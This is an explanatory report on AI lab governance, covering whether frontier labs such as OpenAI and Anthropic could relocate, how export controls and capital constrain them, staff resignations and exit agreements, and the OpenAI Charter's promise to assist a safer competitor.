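| | The legal home moves | Operations move | Staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The company adopts a new one under another state's or country's law | Stays the same | Stays with the old lab; a new lab writes its own |
| Charitable assets | Stay with the charity and keep their purpose | Can move, but keep their purpose | Stay with the charity |
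| Models | Stay where they are | Can move within the US; a move abroad may need a licence | Stay with the old lab |
| Computing power | Stays where it is | Mostly stays, because suppliers own many of the data centres | Stays with the old lab |
| Contracts | Usually continue, though some may need the other side's consent | Continue, including minimum payments | Stay with the old lab; a new lab negotiates its own |
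| People | Keep their jobs | Only those willing and allowed to move | Only those who resign |

Moving a lab's legal home or operations leaves the same people in charge of the same models. It might protect the lab from a government, but it does not restrain the lab's leaders. Staff can put pressure on those leaders by resigning, though they must leave the technology behind.

### OpenAI and California

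In 2025, OpenAI executives discussed leaving California, according to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal. SFist's *OpenAI Rumored to Be Considering Move Out of California* (2025) calls the move a "last-ditch" option to save the company's restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that opposition to the restructuring threatened $19 billion of funding. OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). Both accounts could be true, because executives can discuss an option without planning to use it.

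A move would not by itself have ended either attorney general's claims. Delaware's authority came from the nonprofit's incorporation there, so moving OpenAI's offices to Texas would not have changed it. California law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, according to the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office. To escape that law, OpenAI would have had to stop operating in the state and remove its charitable assets, and the attorney general could have asked a court to keep the assets there. California could also have sued over what the charity had already done.

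The possibility of a move probably mattered more politically than legally. The memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs in California and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit, which state officials would not have wanted to lose.

In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation in California. But this commitment is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. Directors who decided that the mission required a move could argue that the memorandum allowed it, as long as they gave the state 21 days' notice. The commitment covers only the headquarters, and although the memorandum's introduction mentions more hiring in California, it sets no number. OpenAI could therefore put most of its new researchers and computers elsewhere.

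Signing the memorandum made it harder for OpenAI to escape California's authority later. OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets in the state, and that a San Francisco court would settle disputes over the memorandum. It would have difficulty denying either point after moving to another state.

### Foreign invitations to Anthropic

No public evidence shows that any frontier lab has a plan to relocate abroad. DeepMind's founders had a walk-away plan, but it was for leaving Google rather than Britain. Most of the speculation about relocation in 2026 concerned Anthropic, which had two serious disputes with the US government that year.

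The first was over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. When the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, Dario Amodei told CBS that "we are patriotic Americans" and that the limits reflected American values (Fortune, 2026). A week later he said Anthropic had "no choice" but to challenge the designation in court (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*, 2026).

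British officials worked on proposals for Anthropic to have a larger London office and a second stock listing in Britain, according to a Financial Times report that Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London* summarised. In April Anthropic announced new London offices with room for 800 people. Shehadi (2026) reported in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* that this could be a "political signal" to Washington. Anthropic was expanding rather than relocating, and its headquarters stayed in San Francisco.

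The second dispute began on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Britain hoped for an exemption, but *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that White House officials signalled there was "zero chance" of one. Later that month, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, asked the European Commission to explore bringing Anthropic into the European Union. He proposed offering the company legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values.

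Pröll did not explain how Anthropic could make the move, and he acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The British and Austrian proposals show what those governments wanted but are not evidence of Anthropic's own plans.

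Anthropic told investors in October that the government might single it out because of its views on AI policy. Its share filing mentioned licensing restrictions and "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). But companies must warn investors about serious risks whether or not they have a plan to escape them.

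Public invitations may harm the company they are meant to help. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (March 2026), Leicht argued that the US government knew Anthropic could not realistically leave, so an offer from Europe gave the company no bargaining power. The offer could also help officials portray Anthropic as disloyal, and it could force the company to reject the idea publicly.

### How export controls limit a move

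An export control requires a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. US rules also restrict "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The June order required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models to a foreign person, including foreign employees of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

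Anthropic could not sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it had to withdraw the models from many more people than the order covered (Stanciuc, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government let selected organisations use Mythos again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, it dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

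The episode shows why an office abroad gives a lab little independence. While the order was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let foreign researchers in London work on its best models. The government also acted quickly. An official later told Congress that the Commerce Department had not held an interagency review and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The order's legal basis was uncertain. The government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) examined the dispute. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving users access to a model counts as releasing controlled technology to them. The Commerce Department has said that potential access alone is not a release. These doubts would help a lab less if it moved abroad, because it would have to send the model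 itself out of the country.

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* considers what a lab would have to take with it to escape US control:

- Chips. The president can restrict exports of AI chips without a vote in Congress, and moving a company's own chips abroad counts as an export. Smugglers often move a few thousand at a time, but a frontier lab would need millions. At 5,000 chips a shipment, one million would take 200 shipments. The government could also press manufacturers not to sell the lab new chips.
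- Money. A law called the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions with foreign interests during a declared emergency. The lab could lose access to US banks and investors, and to any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States.
- Models and research methods. The government could block their transfer and prosecute executives who ignored the order. A lab could not easily hide a stolen model, because a very capable system that appeared without a large training run would look suspicious.
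- People. Individuals could probably leave with their own money, but hundreds or thousands of employees could not coordinate a move secretly. What they remembered would probably not be enough to compete with the labs that stayed.

Redwood Research concludes that labs cannot credibly threaten the US government with relocation. This conclusion is partly a political prediction, and a court might limit the president's powers. The emergency law has an exception for "informational materials", which TikTok used successfully in court in 2020. A lab might argue that the exception also covers a model's code and data, though it excludes some technology already under export control. Even if the lab won that argument, it would still need access to chips and a bank.

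Leicht thinks a lab could not feasibly leave even if the government did nothing to stop it. In March, one Amazon project was due to give Anthropic about a million chips, while the European Union's public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI processors in total. The chips differ in power, but the gap is still enormous. The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" would not open before 2028. Anthropic would also still owe its cloud suppliers minimum payments if it moved its headquarters.

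Leicht also argued that a frontier lab depends on US capital markets. If it moved abroad, it would have to reassure its investors and raise money on a foreign stock exchange with less capital available.

Leicht proposes a slower approach, in which US labs would put a sizeable minority of their computing power and business in allied democracies, with the US government's knowledge. Allied governments could offer long-term contracts, tax breaks and easier permits for data centres. Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure to provoke the US government, but this conflicts with Leicht's view less than it seems to, because he wants the labs to remain American. His plan would give a lab some protection against trouble in one country while keeping it within the US government's reach.

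### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI

Relocating a frontier lab is still only an idea, but people have already left one lab to build another. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with several former colleagues. He later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to pursue your own with people you trust.

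The employees who left OpenAI could take their skills and reputations but not GPT-3 or the company's computing contracts. California law helped them, because the state's courts refuse to enforce almost all agreements that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor. DeepMind's founders faced stricter British rules. Moving a lab's staff out of California might therefore make it harder for them to leave in protest.

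Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI at a time when a new lab needed far less money to compete. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021, which would have covered little more than a day of its spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A group that left a lab today could still do useful research with $124 million, but it would need far more to compete at the frontier, and would probably have to accept the same kinds of investors and suppliers as the lab it left.

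Leaving OpenAI let Anthropic's founders create the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which they could not have imposed there. They also published the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. These are real achievements, although Anthropic has since weakened its own policy.

The departures are harder to defend as a safeguard at OpenAI itself. They did not give its board any new power or stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI lost some of the senior people most likely to object to its decisions, and it gained a strong competitor that gave it another reason to hurry. Nobody can tell how OpenAI would have behaved if those people had stayed.

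### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who resign can also warn the public about what they saw. OpenAI's exit agreements made this very expensive. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that departing employees had to sign a release to keep shares they had already earned. The arrangement worked like this:

1. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which for many was worth far more than their savings.
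2. When employees left, they had 60 days to sign the release. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, meaning the part they had already earned.
3. The release barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They could not even reveal that it existed.
4. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its organised share sales, which were almost the only way to turn their equity into cash.

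Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much to be free to criticise a former employer, so the silence of other departing staff did not show that they had no concerns.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and that he had signed. He may have signed them without reading the clause, but that would also reflect badly on a chief executive. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

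Anthropic had used similar bans in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the bans conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was removing them.

Withdrawing these terms did not remove the financial pressure. Employees who resign still normally lose the equity they have not yet earned. If they keep shares, a warning that damages the company also costs them money. To make resignation a better safeguard, a lab could promise in its employment contracts never to penalise safety warnings, and could let former staff take part in every share sale on equal terms.

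### The resignations of 2026

Several people left the leading labs in protest during 2026. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in June after its deal with the Pentagon. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

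On 8 October, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is strongest for people whose work mainly makes models more capable, because a lab cannot easily replace its best researchers. Safety staff who have no power to delay a model may also make a lab look more careful than it is, which can reassure regulators and customers without reducing the danger. A warning is also more believable from someone who gave up a well-paid job to issue it than from someone the company still pays.

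The case for staying is strongest for people who can influence particular decisions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, but he remains at the company and considers its current models low-risk. Someone in his position can test models before release and tell managers what the results mean. If every such person left, people who worried less would run the tests. The lab's board would also lose informed sources. OpenAI's directors would have known far less about Altman in 2023 without Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever.

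Employees who stay can still speak up. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But employees can keep finding reasons to stay for one more model, especially while more of their shares are vesting. It would help them to decide in advance what would make the job no longer worth doing, such as managers overruling a safety test or hiding its results from the board.

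People who resign from a lab can also regain influence over it later, though few will get the opportunity. Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, has more formal power over its releases as a member of the Foundation's safety committee than he had as a researcher.

The 2026 resignations drew a lot of attention to AI risk, but no public evidence shows that they delayed a model. The staff letter of November 2023 achieved much more because hundreds of people threatened to leave together and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A similar threat over safety would need comparable support, and the signatories would need a less dangerous place to work.

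### The promise to help a safer competitor

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 addresses racing between rival labs with an unusual promise. OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. If OpenAI kept this promise, it could eventually help researchers who had left for a more careful lab.

The Charter's example of a typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", where success means building AGI. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" and does not explain how to estimate the chance or check a project's values. It also doesn't say how much help OpenAI would give, which could range from sharing safety research to handing over its computing power.

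The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI decides whether its promise applies. Its leaders could avoid acting on the promise by concluding that OpenAI was ahead, that AGI was more than two years away, or that the competitor was not careful enough. Any of these conclusions might be sincere, but a company that wanted to keep competing would also have an incentive to reach them.

Under the current structure, the board of OpenAI Group would normally decide whether to stop competing, and the Foundation would have to approve any sale of a material part of the company. The Foundation's safety committee could halt OpenAI's own releases, but its power to order the company to help a competitor is less clear. Much would depend on whether the directors treated the choice as a safety decision or a business decision, because in a business decision they could also weigh the enormous cost to shareholders.

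The promise has little direct legal force today. In the California memorandum, OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The attorney general could argue that this requires OpenAI to follow those principles, and OpenAI could reply that it requires only publication. No court has decided the question. A competitor could not easily sue for the promised help, because only OpenAI and the state are parties to the memorandum.

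OpenAI might also need to consider competition law. It could decide on its own to stop work, but an agreement between two leading labs that one will stop competing could be illegal, even if both wanted to make AI safer.

The merger that OpenAI's directors discussed with Anthropic in November 2023 did not test OpenAI's promise to help a competitor that is close to building AGI, because nobody had shown that Anthropic was close. To make the promise usable, OpenAI could let an independent panel decide when a competitor had met the conditions, and state in advance what help it would provide. It could also put the commitment in the public benefit corporation's charter and require the Foundation's consent to remove it. The panel would need confidential information from both labs, and the competitor might refuse to share it.
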